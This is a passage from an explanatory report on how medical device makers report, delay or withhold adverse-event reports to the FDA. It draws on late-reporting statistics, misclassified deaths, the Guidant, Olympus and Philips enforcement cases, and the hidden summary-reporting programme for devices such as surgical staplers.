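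Reports about riskier devices were more often late. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from class I (low risk) to class III (high risk). Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about class I devices. But a few companies sent most of the late reports, so one company's backlog could change the figure for a whole class, and makers of high-risk devices may not be slower in general.

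### Three companies sent more than half of the late reports

Becton Dickinson sent 25.2% of all late reports, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%, according to Schneider. The three companies made up one in a thousand of the manufacturers but sent 54.8% of late reports, or about 329,000. Late reports were also concentrated among a few products. The study's abstract attributes the 54.8% to three manufacturers and 13 devices together, but Medical Device Network reported the devices' share separately, as 50.4%. The products with the most late reports included Becton Dickinson's infusion pumps, Abbott's glucose monitors and Medtronic's insulin pumps.

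These are counts, not rates. A company that sells many pumps will file many reports, and some will be late even if it is no slower than its competitors.

Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them, or about 42,000. Its maker filed a steady flow of reports on time, then sent all the late ones in the month it issued a recall. Everhart told the Association of Health Care Journalists that this bunching suggests some manufacturers "might be sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way".

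Becton Dickinson gave a different explanation. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the reports arose from a March 2020 inspection and the company's related review of 2 million service records going back to 2018. The spokesperson said the company had found the events in its own records and had not delayed reports of customer complaints, and that it had since improved its IT and quality systems.

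That may well be true, but the company then seems to have failed in a different way, by holding information about a large number of reportable events without recognising them, as physicians did with morcellator injuries. A manufacturer counts as aware of an event once any employee learns of it, and somebody presumably wrote or read each service record at the time. The inspection apparently did more to bring these reports out than the 30-day deadline had. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, did not respond to HealthDay's request for comment for *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects*.

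Targeted enforcement looks attractive because a few companies filed so many of the late reports, and the FDA would not need many inspectors to pursue them. If the three companies with the most late reports had filed them all on time, the late share of reports with usable dates would have fallen from 16.0% to 7.2%.

However, Medical Device Network also gave a mean late rate of 23.4% per manufacturer, well above the rate for all reports. That mean counts a company with five reports as heavily as one with half a million, so companies that file few reports must generally file a larger share of them late. Action against the top three manufacturers would remove more than half of the late reports, but it would change the typical manufacturer's behavior only if the others took it as a warning.

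Batching also makes enforcement harder. Until it submits the batch, a company holding back thousands of reports can look punctual, as the glucose monitor's maker did. Everhart told Schneider that the FDA "can't really stop it until after it happens".

Everhart and colleagues recommended that the FDA make more use of its existing powers, which range from warning letters to product seizures and criminal prosecution. They also suggested that the agency or an outside organisation regularly publish a list of the manufacturers or devices with the most late reports. In their view, the large share of reports that arrive on time shows that companies can meet the deadline.

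The study did not test whether any of these measures would work. Ten years earlier, its co-author Pinar Karaca-Mandic had been cautious about similar proposals for drug companies. She told Psychiatric News that it was difficult to say how effective enforcement would be without knowing what it would cost (*1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported*).

The FDA may also have fewer people to do the work. Its device centre laid off about 180 employees in February 2025 and later reinstated some of them. Everhart, speaking to AHCJ within weeks of the layoffs, predicted that the cuts would very likely fall hardest on staff who monitor devices already on the market, since manufacturers' fees pay for the people who review new ones.

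### The company supplies the awareness date

All of these results depend on a date that the company enters itself. The FDA knows when a report arrived, but normally only the company knows when an employee first heard of the event.

Suppose a sales representative hears about a pump failure on 1 March, the complaints department logs it on 1 June, and the company files a report on 20 June. The rules count from 1 March, so the report took 111 days and was 81 days overdue. If the company enters 1 June as its awareness date, the report appears to have taken 19 days and counts as on time.

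Everhart and colleagues acknowledged that manufacturers may misreport these dates. Honest mistakes could make a report look earlier or later than it was, but a company has nothing to gain by making itself look late, so the true rate of late reporting is probably higher than the one they calculated.

Becton Dickinson's reports show how the measure can penalise companies for candour. The reports counted as late only because the company entered awareness dates more than 30 days before it filed. If it had instead entered the day its reviewers opened each old service record, many of the reports might have counted as on time.

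The study also leaves out any delay before the company heard of the event. That delay is often impossible to calculate. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience Database*, which examined 1,016 reports about magnetically expanding spinal rods, found that most gave no date for the event.

Research on medicines provides better evidence that companies manipulate dates. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million reports that drug companies sent the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014. All concerned serious reactions that the drug's label didn't mention, and companies must report such reactions within 15 days. The FDA received 160,383 of the reports (9.9%) late, and 40,464 of the late reports involved a death.

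Drug companies were slower to report deaths than other events, sending 88.3% of death reports on time compared with 90.7% of the others, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. Another 6.4% of death reports took 16 to 90 days, 2.5% took 91 to 180 days, and 2.8% took longer. Death reports were still more likely to be late after the researchers accounted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, who had told the company, and whether the company filed on paper, according to The Hospitalist's *Reporting delays are illegal, dangerous*.

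The gap is only 2.4 percentage points, and companies may take longer to verify a death, although the law gives them no extra time. Device makers were late less often with deaths than with injuries, at least before any such adjustments. Together, the two studies do not support a general claim that companies hold back reports of deaths.

The drug figures probably understate the problem too. Iván Marinovic, one of the researchers, pointed out in Andrews (2015), *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, that a company can escape the 15-day deadline by classing a reaction as less than serious or by giving a false date for when it first heard of it. The FDA had sent companies letters complaining of both practices. The letters are evidence that the FDA believed companies were doing this, but they don't establish how often it happened.

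Ma and Marinovic's preferred remedy was for patients and doctors to report directly to the FDA, which would make the company's awareness date irrelevant. In 2013 the agency received only about 30,000 of 640,000 drug reports directly. For devices, Everhart's team recommended that the FDA reject electronic reports without an awareness date. That would prevent missing dates, but a company could still enter a false one.

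An inspector can catch a false date only by comparing it with the company's complaint files, emails or service records. A late date would be harder to challenge under California's AI law because, unlike the device rules, it does not specify whose knowledge counts.

### Deaths filed under other categories

A report filed on time is less useful if the company puts it in the wrong category. The filer classifies the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The FDA requires the death category whenever the device may have contributed to a patient's death or the cause of death is unknown.

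*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) checked how often reporters followed this rule. The researchers used software to search the written descriptions in MAUDE reports from December 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". The software identified 290,141 reports of a serious injury or death. Reporters had classed 151,145 of these as deaths and 138,996 as something else. The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 reports not classed as deaths and found that the patient had died in 23%.

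Applied to the whole set, that comes to about 31,552 misfiled deaths. The share of all deaths that reporters had put in another category is therefore:

31,552 ÷ (151,145 + 31,552) = 17%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 19%. Some news articles confused the two percentages. For example, *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, gave 23% as the share of deaths that those filing device reports had misclassified.

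An earlier, smaller study found a higher rate for one product. Researchers searched 10,558 reports on two heart valve devices, according to MassDevice, a trade publication. For one of the devices, the MitraClip, reporters had classed 97 of 392 deaths (24.7%) as injuries or malfunctions, according to *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter* in Cardiovascular News.

A report's category may determine whether anyone at the FDA reads it. Lalani's team wrote that the agency routinely reviews all reports classed as deaths, but not all other reports. But an FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency reviews every device report. About 150,000 reports were arriving each month at the time, more than twice as many as in 2014, so any review of an ordinary malfunction report was probably brief.

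The FDA also disputed some of the misclassifications. It argued that the word "death" in a report does not necessarily place it in the death category, because many of the reports concerned class III devices used in patients who were already very ill. This objection is reasonable, since pumps that support a failing heart were the most common device in the sample, at 13.3% of reports, and some of those patients would have died however well the pump worked. However, the rule requires the death category whenever the cause is unknown, so a reporter needs some grounds for ruling out the device as the cause. The agency asked the researchers for the disputed reports so that it could assess them itself.

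Madris Kinard, a co-author and former FDA official, agreed that a misfiled report does not always mean an unsafe device caused the death. Kinard also runs Device Events, the company whose software the team used, and so has a commercial interest in showing that MAUDE needs better searching.

Misfiled deaths also affect the figures on lateness, because Everhart's team relied on the categories manufacturers had chosen. If 17% of deaths were misfiled in their data too, the true number would be about 16,400 rather than 13,587. The other 2,800 or so would have been counted as injuries or malfunctions, which were reported late more often. The finding that device makers report deaths relatively promptly is therefore less certain than it appears.

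### Events that never reach the database

The 71% measures timeliness only among the reports the FDA received, so it doesn't show how many reportable events went unreported. An event that a company never reports has no date of receipt and cannot count as late. A company that promptly filed half of its reportable events and ignored the rest would therefore have a perfect record in the BMJ study, and would look better than one that filed all of them late.

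Manufacturers can receive far more complaints than the FDA does. Between 2002 and 2013, about 32,000 women reported adverse events to the maker of the birth control implant Essure, but the FDA received only 1,023 reports, about 3% as many, according to figures from Lalani's study in MedTech Dive. Many of the complaints may have been too minor for the law to require a report, so the 3% doesn't measure how complete the manufacturer's reporting was. However, the manufacturer decided which complaints were too minor to report.

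William Feldman and Aaron Kesselheim, of Harvard Medical School, argued in an editorial published with the BMJ study that better enforcement would not be enough. They wanted Congress to support active surveillance using data from routine health care, with MAUDE as a "useful adjunct". Researchers could then compare patients who have a particular device with similar patients who do not, and look for an excess of injuries.

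The FDA has found this difficult to build. According to AHCJ, GAO found that the main obstacles were too little funding and the limited use of unique device identifiers in health records and insurance claims. Without these codes, a hospital record may show that a patient received a hip implant but not which one.

Patient records also have gaps. One expert interviewed by AHCJ defended MAUDE because it includes malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again, along with a written account of each event. Two-thirds of the late reports in the BMJ study concerned malfunctions. If a nurse replaces a failed pump before the patient is harmed, an insurance claim is unlikely to mention the failure, and the FDA will probably learn of it only if the manufacturer reports it.

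## Enforcement against device makers: Guidant, Olympus and Philips

Manufacturers decide which events to report, and outsiders seldom see the ones they leave out. Criminal investigators and FDA inspectors sometimes do, because they can examine a company's complaint records, test results and emails. Their inquiries into Guidant, Olympus and Philips produced some of the best evidence of what companies knew and did not report. These companies are not a representative sample of the industry, since the authorities tend to investigate this closely only when something has gone badly wrong.

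Prosecutors charged Guidant's subsidiary and Olympus with shipping "misbranded" devices. Under US law, a device becomes misbranded when its maker fails to file a required incident report, and selling it across state lines is then a crime, as FDA Law Blog's *Failure to File Adverse Event Reports Results in Criminal Pleas* (2018) explains. The offence is a misdemeanour, or a felony if the company meant to defraud or mislead. One missing report can therefore make every unit sold in the following months illegal, so the penalties can be far larger than a late report alone would seem to justify.

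### Guidant: 172 reports filed and 2,628 withheld

Surgeons used the Ancure graft to repair a bulge in the abdominal aorta, part of the body's largest artery. EndoVascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the heart device company Guidant, sold the device from September 1999 until March 2001.

The company could not plausibly say it had been unaware of the failures. The FDA had approved the Ancure on condition that a sales representative attend every operation, and staff repeatedly tabulated the malfunctions and sent the results to company officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2003). EndoVascular filed 172 incident reports. When it pleaded guilty in June 2003, it admitted that it should have filed another 2,628, including 12 about deaths and 57 about emergencies in which the surgeon had to switch to a more invasive operation. Completeness was therefore:

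172 ÷ (172 + 2,628) = 6.1%

This can rarely be calculated for any device, and it can be here only because the company had recorded the events and later confessed. The company had sold 7,632 devices, so there was more than one reportable event for every three devices sold. Based on the 172 reports alone, the rate would have appeared to be about one for every 44.

Most of the malfunctions involved the graft's delivery system, which could get stuck inside the patient. Open surgery to remove it was a reportable event. Sales representatives tried to avoid such surgery by telling surgeons to break the device's handle and pull out the catheters inside it one by one. Nobody had tested this technique or trained doctors to use it. After a patient died in an operation where the surgeon had tried it, a group of employees concluded that the company had to tell the FDA. The company did not, and its representatives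 kept describing the technique to surgeons. The representatives had an obvious medical reason to avoid open surgery, so it isn't clear how much the wish to avoid a report mattered.

An FDA inspector came close to finding the problem in July 2000 by asking for every complaint about one type of malfunction, but the company listed only 55 of the hundreds it knew about. Three months later, seven anonymous employees wrote to the FDA. *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003*, the FDA's summary of the case, mentions two anonymous letters and an inquiry from the office of Senator Edward Kennedy. An investigation that the company authorised then found that some of the employees' allegations were true. On 23 March 2001 EndoVascular told the FDA about 2,623 unfiled reports, nearly all of those it later admitted.

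EndoVascular pleaded guilty to ten felonies, nine for shipping misbranded devices and one for lying to the FDA about the complaints. It paid $92.4 million, of which $49 million settled civil claims that Medicare and other public health programmes had paid for faulty devices. The plea came two years and eight months after the employees' letter.

According to CBS News' *Medical Firm Hid Surgery Flaws*, Guidant said it had resolved the problems before it put the device back on sale in 2001, five months after withdrawing it. The charges did not concern successfully implanted grafts, and the FDA told patients with these grafts that the case did not affect them.

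### Olympus: findings in Europe that did not reach the FDA

Olympus withheld far fewer reports than EndoVascular did, and the case against it was mainly about its failure to update reports it had already filed. The device was the TJF-Q180V, a duodenoscope, the type of device that helped prompt the FDA's hospital inspections in 2015. Olympus companies had about 85% of the American duodenoscope market. Earlier Olympus models had an open channel near the tip for a control wire. Olympus sealed this channel on the TJF-Q180V, intending to keep bodily fluids out so that hospitals would not have to clean it.

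A manufacturer that sells a device in the United States must report incidents with it anywhere in the world, and has 30 days to file a supplement when it receives important new information. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Olympus Medical Systems Corporation* (2018), the company admitted failures over infections at three European hospitals:

| Hospital | First report to the FDA | New information | Report that was missing |
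|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus Medical Center, Netherlands | May 2012 | August 2012: English translation of an expert's report on faults in the scope | Supplement, filed March 2015 |
| Clinique de Bercy, France | December 2012 | April 2013: laboratory found bacteria on the scope even after cleaning by Olympus's instructions | Supplement, never filed |
| Kremlin-Bicêtre, France | None at the time | July 2012: French subsidiary told of five infections; July 2013: Japanese manufacturer received an email about a contaminated scope | Initial report, filed July 2016 |

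The first report on Erasmus shows why updates matter. About 22 patients had caught the same bacterium after doctors used the same scope on them. Olympus told the FDA that it could not establish the cause and that the source might be something else in the hospital. Arjo Loeve, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, then took the scope apart and found crevices in the tip that were very hard to clean, deposits in the supposedly sealed area, and a seal that probably did not work. He recommended that Olympus investigate all such scopes immediately. The infections counted towards completeness because the FDA had a report of them, even though that report did not identify the design fault and suggested another possible source.

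The U.S. Department of Justice's formal charges, *United States of America v. Olympus Medical Systems Corporation*, offer an explanation. Until early 2012, American staff filed Olympus's reports on worldwide incidents. The company then moved responsibility for incidents outside the Americas to Japan, where employees received minimal training and were unsure when they had to file a supplemental report. Some asked for more training and resources, but managers refused. Olympus pleaded guilty, but the facts it agreed to in the plea do not include these details, which are better treated as the prosecutors' account.

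Hisao Yabe, the company's most senior regulatory official, also pleaded guilty. Yabe admitted knowing that Olympus had to file supplements and being involved in the failure to file one about Erasmus. In *United States of America v. Hisao Yabe*, the U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that Yabe was the manager who refused the requests for help, and that an internal document sent to Yabe around October 2013 stated that a supplement was required. Yabe had told staff to file one if the law required it, according to the same charges, but nobody did so for another 17 months.

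European regulators knew about the problem well before the FDA. The Dutch health inspectorate had considered Loeve's report by December 2012, and the following month an Olympus subsidiary sent European customers a notice suggesting a small brush that could reach further into the tip. In March 2014 the French regulator told Olympus it still had "legitimate doubt" that hospitals could clean the scope properly. The FDA learned of Loeve's report only in October 2014, and not from Olympus, which had held it for over two years. The FDA then asked Olympus's American subsidiary whether the company had heard of the report. New American cleaning instructions requiring the brush came out in March 2015, 26 months after the European notice.

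The FDA's delay was not entirely due to Olympus. The agency had started its own review of infections from duodenoscopes in September 2013, and in October 2013 Olympus mentioned some of the Bercy laboratory's findings in a table attached to a letter. Faster communication between regulators might also have brought Loeve's report to the FDA sooner.

In December 2018, just over four years after the FDA learned of Loeve's report, Olympus pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours and agreed to pay an $80 million fine and forfeit $5 million. Prosecutors accepted that they had not established that the missing reports directly harmed specific people. Olympus's president, Hiroyuki Sasa, said the company "deeply regrets" its failure to file and update the reports, according to Medical Device Network's *Olympus Medical settles US probe*.

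### Philips: complaints that the company did not class as reportable

Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, makes ventilators and the CPAP and BiPAP machines that help people with sleep apnoea breathe at night. It put polyurethane foam in many of them to reduce noise. The foam could crumble in heat and humidity, and users could then breathe in particles or chemicals from it. In June 2021 Philips announced a recall that eventually covered over 15 million devices.

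FDA (2021), an inspection report on the company's factory in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, sets out what staff knew before then. These are an investigator's observations and not a final finding by the agency:

- In October 2015 Philips Respironics emailed its foam supplier about foam breaking down, and in November it learned that another Philips company had begun replacing parts of some ventilators for that reason.
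- In August 2016 the supplier confirmed that the foam was likely to degrade, and laboratory tests found that it resisted heat and humidity poorly.
- In April 2018 the company opened an internal investigation into foam in its Trilogy ventilators. It closed the investigation that June, after telling service staff to replace the foam during maintenance, but kept the same foam in the design.
- By January 2020 senior managers were discussing the problem in CPAP and BiPAP machines as well as ventilators. They took no further corrective action until April 2021.

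From 2011 to April 2021 Philips filed 30 incident reports that it linked to foam breakdown, according to FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). None described an injury or death. How small a share of the complaints that was depends on which complaints one counts:

| Complaints counted | Number | 30 reports as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Philips's own list of confirmed foam complaints, 2014 to April 2021 | 1,254 | 2.4% |
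| Complaints that journalists found Philips had withheld over 11 years, plus the 30 it reported | more than 3,730 | under 0.8% |
| Complaints since 2008 containing words such as "foam", "debris" or "black" | more than 222,000 | about 0.01% |

None of these percentages measures completeness, because the periods differ and the law does not require a report for every complaint. The largest total is particularly weak evidence. It came from a keyword search in the FDA's inspection, and the keywords included "airway", which must appear in many breathing-machine complaints unrelated to foam. Philips's chief executive objected to the FDA's use of the number, according to Medtech Insight's *‘A Very Broad Search’*. But Philips's own list was too short, because it left out 7 of the 17 complaints that the company had examined in 2018.

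The figure of 3,700 comes from ProPublica's *Philips Kept Warnings About Dangerous CPAPs Secret*, a joint investigation with the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. In the FDA's database, the journalists found thousands of reports that Philips had submitted after the recall about complaints it had received earlier, more than 2,500 of them over two years late. Philips said it had previously determined that the complaints were not reportable and had filed them later "out of an abundance of caution", but the FDA said Philips had held numerous complaints it should have submitted.

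That disagreement is about how to classify malfunctions. Whether a malfunction is reportable depends on how dangerous a repeat would be, and the company makes that judgement itself. In a 2018 assessment, Philips rated harm from degraded foam in its Trilogy ventilators as unlikely. The FDA's investigator found that the assessment relied on only 17 complaints and on filters that the machines could run without. The investigator also found that it assumed patients' airways would clear foam particles as a healthy person's would, although people who need ventilators often have damaged lungs.

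Once a company decides that a fault is unlikely to hurt anyone, staff can apply that decision to every later complaint about it. One mistaken assessment can then keep hundreds of events out of the regulator's database, even if no employee deliberately hides anything. Philips' *Respironics FAQs* says the company evaluated foam complaints "on a case-by-case basis" before 2021. Reviewing complaints one at a time can also miss a fault, because black specks reported by one customer look like dirt, and only a count of similar complaints shows that the foam may be at fault.

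Philips says it acted once it understood, in early 2021, how significant the problem might be. Philips (2023) rejected the newspapers' characterisations and apologised for the distress to patients. The company also says later tests found that chemicals from its popular DreamStation CPAP machine and similar devices were within safety limits, but experts consulted by the journalists dispute this. If the tests are right, more of the early complaints may have been unreportable. However, ProPublica obtained internal evaluations from late 2020 that called the risk "unacceptable" and found that the foam could cause serious injury. Any foam complaint received after that was very likely reportable.

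The recall greatly increased the number of reports. Between April 2021 and September 2023 the FDA received more than 116,000 reports that linked the machines to known or suspected foam breakdown, including 561 reports of deaths. That is nearly 3,900 a month, compared with about three a year before. More than 48,000 arrived between May and July 2022 alone. Philips (2023) attributed the rise in complaints to its public statements and the recall. This is a textbook case of stimulated reporting, because the rise was far too large to be explained by the foam becoming more dangerous in 2021.

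The FDA warned that such reports cannot show how often the foam harmed people or whether it caused a particular death. The surge therefore does not show that 116,000 earlier events went unreported. The complaints already in Philips's files when the recall began are much better evidence of underreporting.

In April 2024 a federal court approved a consent decree, a settlement that the court can enforce. The decree stopped Philips from making most sleep and breathing devices at three Pennsylvania sites until the company met certain conditions, with exceptions for medically necessary devices. According to ProPublica's *After Recall, Philips Must Launch New Safeguards in DOJ Agreement*, Philips must also accept regular inspections for five years, hire an independent monitor and pay part of its revenue to the government.

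The government's complaint alleged that Philips had poor manufacturing practices and failed to tell the FDA in writing when it corrected or withdrew devices to reduce a health risk, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics*. For example, the FDA's investigator had found that Philips did not report its 2018 instruction to replace ventilator foam. The duty to report such actions is separate from incident reporting, so the decree does not punish Philips for withholding incident reports. Philips settled without any finding of liability, so the government's claims remain allegations, unlike the failures that EndoVascular and Olympus admitted.

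### How large the penalties were

The size of a penalty had little to do with the number of missing reports:

| | Ancure | Olympus duodenoscope | Philips breathing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports missing or late | 2,628 (admitted) | 3 sets (admitted) | More than 3,700 (journalists' count) |
| Payment to the government | $92.4 million | $85 million | A share of revenue |
| Scale of the business | 7,632 devices sold | About $40 million revenue and $33 million gross profit from the scopes, August 2012 to October 2014 | About $800 million operating profit in 2020 from ventilators, CPAP machines and other devices |
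| Time from the FDA's first warning to the outcome | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 2 months | 3 years |

EndoVascular's payment worked out to about $12,100 for each Ancure it sold, or $35,000 for each unfiled report. Olympus's worked out to about $28 million for each hospital about which it failed to file or update reports. Olympus's payment was more than twice its revenue from the scopes in the period and over two and a half times its gross profit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes*.

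The plea agreement shows how the two sides justified the Olympus fine. They multiplied the company's $33 million gain by a range of 1.4 to 2.8 that reflected its culpability. A senior employee's involvement raised the range, while cooperation lowered it. The result was $46.2 million to $92.4 million, and they settled on $80 million. A company certain of such a fine would lose money by withholding reports, but the fine deters only in proportion to the chance of being caught. If Olympus had thought it had a one in ten chance of paying $85 million, the expected cost would have been $8.5 million, about a quarter of the gain.

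The FDA can seek civil penalties without a criminal case, but these are much smaller. Section 333(f) of title 21 of the US Code limits them to $15,000 for each violation and $1 million for all violations decided in one proceeding, before adjustments for inflation. It also allows them for a failure to file incident reports only if the failure was a significant or knowing departure from the rules or posed a risk to public health. A company that files one report a few weeks late, with no danger to patients, may therefore face no civil penalty.

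The $1 million limit reduces penalties most in the worst cases. At $15,000 per missing report, EndoVascular would have been fined $39 million for its 2,628 missing reports. Under the limit, the penalty in a single proceeding would have been $1 million, or about $380 a report. For Olympus, $1 million would have been 3% of the gross profit from the scopes. The government obtained larger sums through criminal law and, in the Ancure case, claims on behalf of public health programmes, but those routes require more evidence and took years.

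Warning letters are a milder and more common tool. In them, the FDA describes violations it believes it has found and asks the company to correct them, but does not impose a fine. Philips Respironics had already received two about the Murrysville site, and a subsidiary had received another. In 2024 the government alleged that the company's violations resembled those behind the earlier letters. If so, the letters had not been enough to change its practices, at least in manufacturing.

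### How the authorities found out

The FDA did not uncover any of these cases by noticing that a company was filing too few reports. Employees exposed EndoVascular, the FDA learned of the Delft report from a source other than Olympus, and Philips itself told the agency about the foam while preparing the recall.

Complaint files are a better place to look for missing reports. Manufacturers must keep them and have written procedures for evaluating each complaint, so an inspector can check for complaints that should have been reported. But in 2015 the FDA looked at incident reporting in well under half of its device inspections. The Ancure inspection also shows how easily a company can mislead an inspector who relies on it to select the complaints. In the Philips inspection, the FDA examined the results of a keyword search of the complaint database. Using a search made it harder for the company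 to leave complaints out, but it returned over 222,000 results, far too many for inspectors to read in full.

Even honest staff may miss relevant reports when they search for them. In early 2021 Philips searched the FDA's public database for its own reports about foam in Trilogy ventilators and found three. Its 2018 investigation had listed 17 complaints, and at least 14 of them had matching reports in the FDA's system. The search missed most of these, so it could not be relied on to find cases Philips didn't already know about.

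The Olympus agreement required regular checks on the company's reporting. An independent expert had to audit its reporting procedures and then, in each of the next two years, examine a statistically valid sample of its incident reporting records. The president had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the board had to review it. Missed obligations could bring penalties of $5,000 a day. Sampling is a sensible way to handle a large volume of records, but only if the sample includes complaints that staff decided not to report. A sample limited to events that staff had already identified as reportable will miss the kind of error that Philips made.

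Whistleblowers are useful because they may know which records investigators should ask for. The seven EndoVascular employees succeeded three months after an inspector had failed. The US False Claims Act also gives some whistleblowers a financial reward, by letting private citizens sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. One such lawsuit led investigators to Dentsply, a dental company that had received complaints of fractured teeth and damaged roots from a dental cement but filed no reports with the FDA. Dentsply paid $600,000 in 2003 to settle claims over cement it had sold to the military and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

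But the authorities cannot rely on employees to come forward. At Olympus, staff raised their worries about training with their supervisors, and the charges do not mention anyone contacting the FDA. Former Philips engineers and safety supervisors spoke to ProPublica, but anonymously and after the recall. Employees may also not realise that a fault needs reporting if the company has officially classed it as harmless.

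### Whether enforcement improves reporting

Enforcement can prompt companies to disclose overdue reports. EndoVascular disclosed its 2,623 missing reports within six months of the employees' letter, Philips submitted thousands of old complaints after the FDA became involved, and Becton Dickinson attributed many of its late reports to a 2020 inspection.

There is much less evidence that companies report better afterwards. As part of its 2003 settlement, Guidant agreed to a compliance programme in which EndoVascular would concentrate on complaint handling and incident reporting, according to AuntMinnie's *Guidant and OIG reach agreement* (2003). In April 2010 Guidant pleaded guilty again, this time to withholding information from the FDA about catastrophic failures in implanted defibrillators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty*.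 Dentsply, which had also settled in 2003, sent about a tenth of all the late reports that Everhart's team found between 2019 and 2022. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *With every breath* found that Philips and its subsidiaries had been late in reporting at least 60,000 complaints since 2010, a period in which prosecutors fined Olympus $80 million for similar failures.

These examples suggest that a large penalty does not reliably fix a company's reporting, let alone a whole industry's. They do not show that penalties have no effect, because Guidant and Dentsply were large companies with many products, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without the earlier cases. The examples are also a biased sample, because a company that improved after a settlement would not appear among later offenders.

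A better test would compare the change in companies' late-reporting rates after warning letters or prosecutions with the change at similar companies against which the FDA took no action. This comparison could still mislead, because a company that searches its old files and honestly records when it learned of each event will look worse, as Becton Dickinson did.

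## Reports the public could not see: the FDA's summary reporting exemption

EndoVascular and Philips kept events from the FDA, but until 2019 manufacturers could also, with the FDA's permission, report events that the public never saw. Under the Alternative Summary Reporting (ASR) programme, a manufacturer with an exemption sent the agency a regular spreadsheet of injuries and malfunctions instead of a separate report on each one. The spreadsheets went into an internal database, not MAUDE, so anyone who relied on MAUDE in those years was missing a large part of the record. The consulting firm Pharm3r later calculated that summary reports made up about 40% of all device reports the FDA received over two decades, according to Kaiser Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research*.

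### Why the FDA created the exemption

In Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, the FDA official who signed the programme's founding memo, described how it began. Thousands of reports were arriving each month, and the agency had about 15 people to review them. Many were so alike that reading them one at a time was "mind-numbing". Kessler thought a spreadsheet would let reviewers quickly spot new problems or a rise in familiar ones.

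The memo, FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval for Adverse Events* (1997), offered quarterly reporting to makers of 12 types of device, including catheters, dental implants, breast implants, mechanical heart valves and pacemaker electrodes. The FDA's justification was that it already knew these devices' problems well and had received reports of them for years. Manufacturers still had to investigate every event and keep a file on it, and the agency could ask for a full report at any time. They also had to keep filing individual reports of the events most likely to need attention, including:

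- deaths, except those involving mechanical heart valves that had been in the patient for at least five years;
- events urgent enough for the five-day deadline;
- several serious injuries from a single event or failure;
- fires and explosions;
- events that the manufacturer considered unusual.

At first manufacturers sent only totals for each model. From October 1999 they gave each event its own line, as the FDA explained in guidance issued in 2000 under part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Each line listed the company's complaint number, the model, the date the company learned of the event, a letter showing whether it was a death, injury or malfunction, and codes for the problem and the findings, but included no written account of what happened.

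The FDA later acknowledged in its *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers* (2017) that outsiders would find such coded lines hard to interpret. For example, a line with codes for corrosion and an electrical fault does not show which caused the other. The agency said its own staff understood the data well enough, partly because manufacturers had described the types of event when they applied for the exemption.

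The FDA granted 108 exemptions over the life of the programme, and the number of events in the summaries rose from 431,000 in 2014 to 481,000 in 2017. The original list of devices was public, but the agency later refused to give Kaiser Health News a complete one. Robert Califf, who was the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told its reporters he had never heard of the programme.

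### Surgical staplers: 84 public reports and nearly 10,000 others

A surgical stapler cuts tissue inside the body and seals the edges with staples. If it fails to seal a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. The FDA opened the exemption programme to staplers in January 2001, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*. Covidien, a leading manufacturer that Medtronic now owns, used the exemption, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not.

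The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler locked. He searched MAUDE for similar cases and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Kaiser Health News found that in 2016 companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the internal database. The public share was therefore about:

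84 ÷ (84 + 10,000) = 0.8%

That figure exaggerates how little the public could see, because companies also filed public reports about the same failures under "staples", a separate category. In March 2019 the FDA published a count of individual reports that combined the two categories. Two months later it added the summaries, with the totals that appear in ECRI's *4 ways to prevent harm from surgical staplers*, by a nonprofit organisation that advises hospitals on device safety:

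| Staplers and staples | Individual reports, January 2011 to March 2018 | Individual reports and summaries, 2011 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | More than 9,000 | 11,181 |
| Malfunctions | More than 32,000 | 98,404 |
| Total | More than 41,000 | 109,997 |

The second column covers nine more months, so the summaries do not explain the whole difference. According to Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, the summaries contained more than 56,000 malfunctions that the agency had not previously disclosed. That is 51% of all the reports and 57% of the malfunctions.

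Surgeons could have known that staplers sometimes killed patients, since reports of those deaths went into MAUDE. ECRI had put staplers on its annual list of the ten worst technology hazards in 2010 and 2017. But surgeons could not see how many malfunctions companies had reported, so a surgeon whose stapler jammed could easily have thought it was a rare event.

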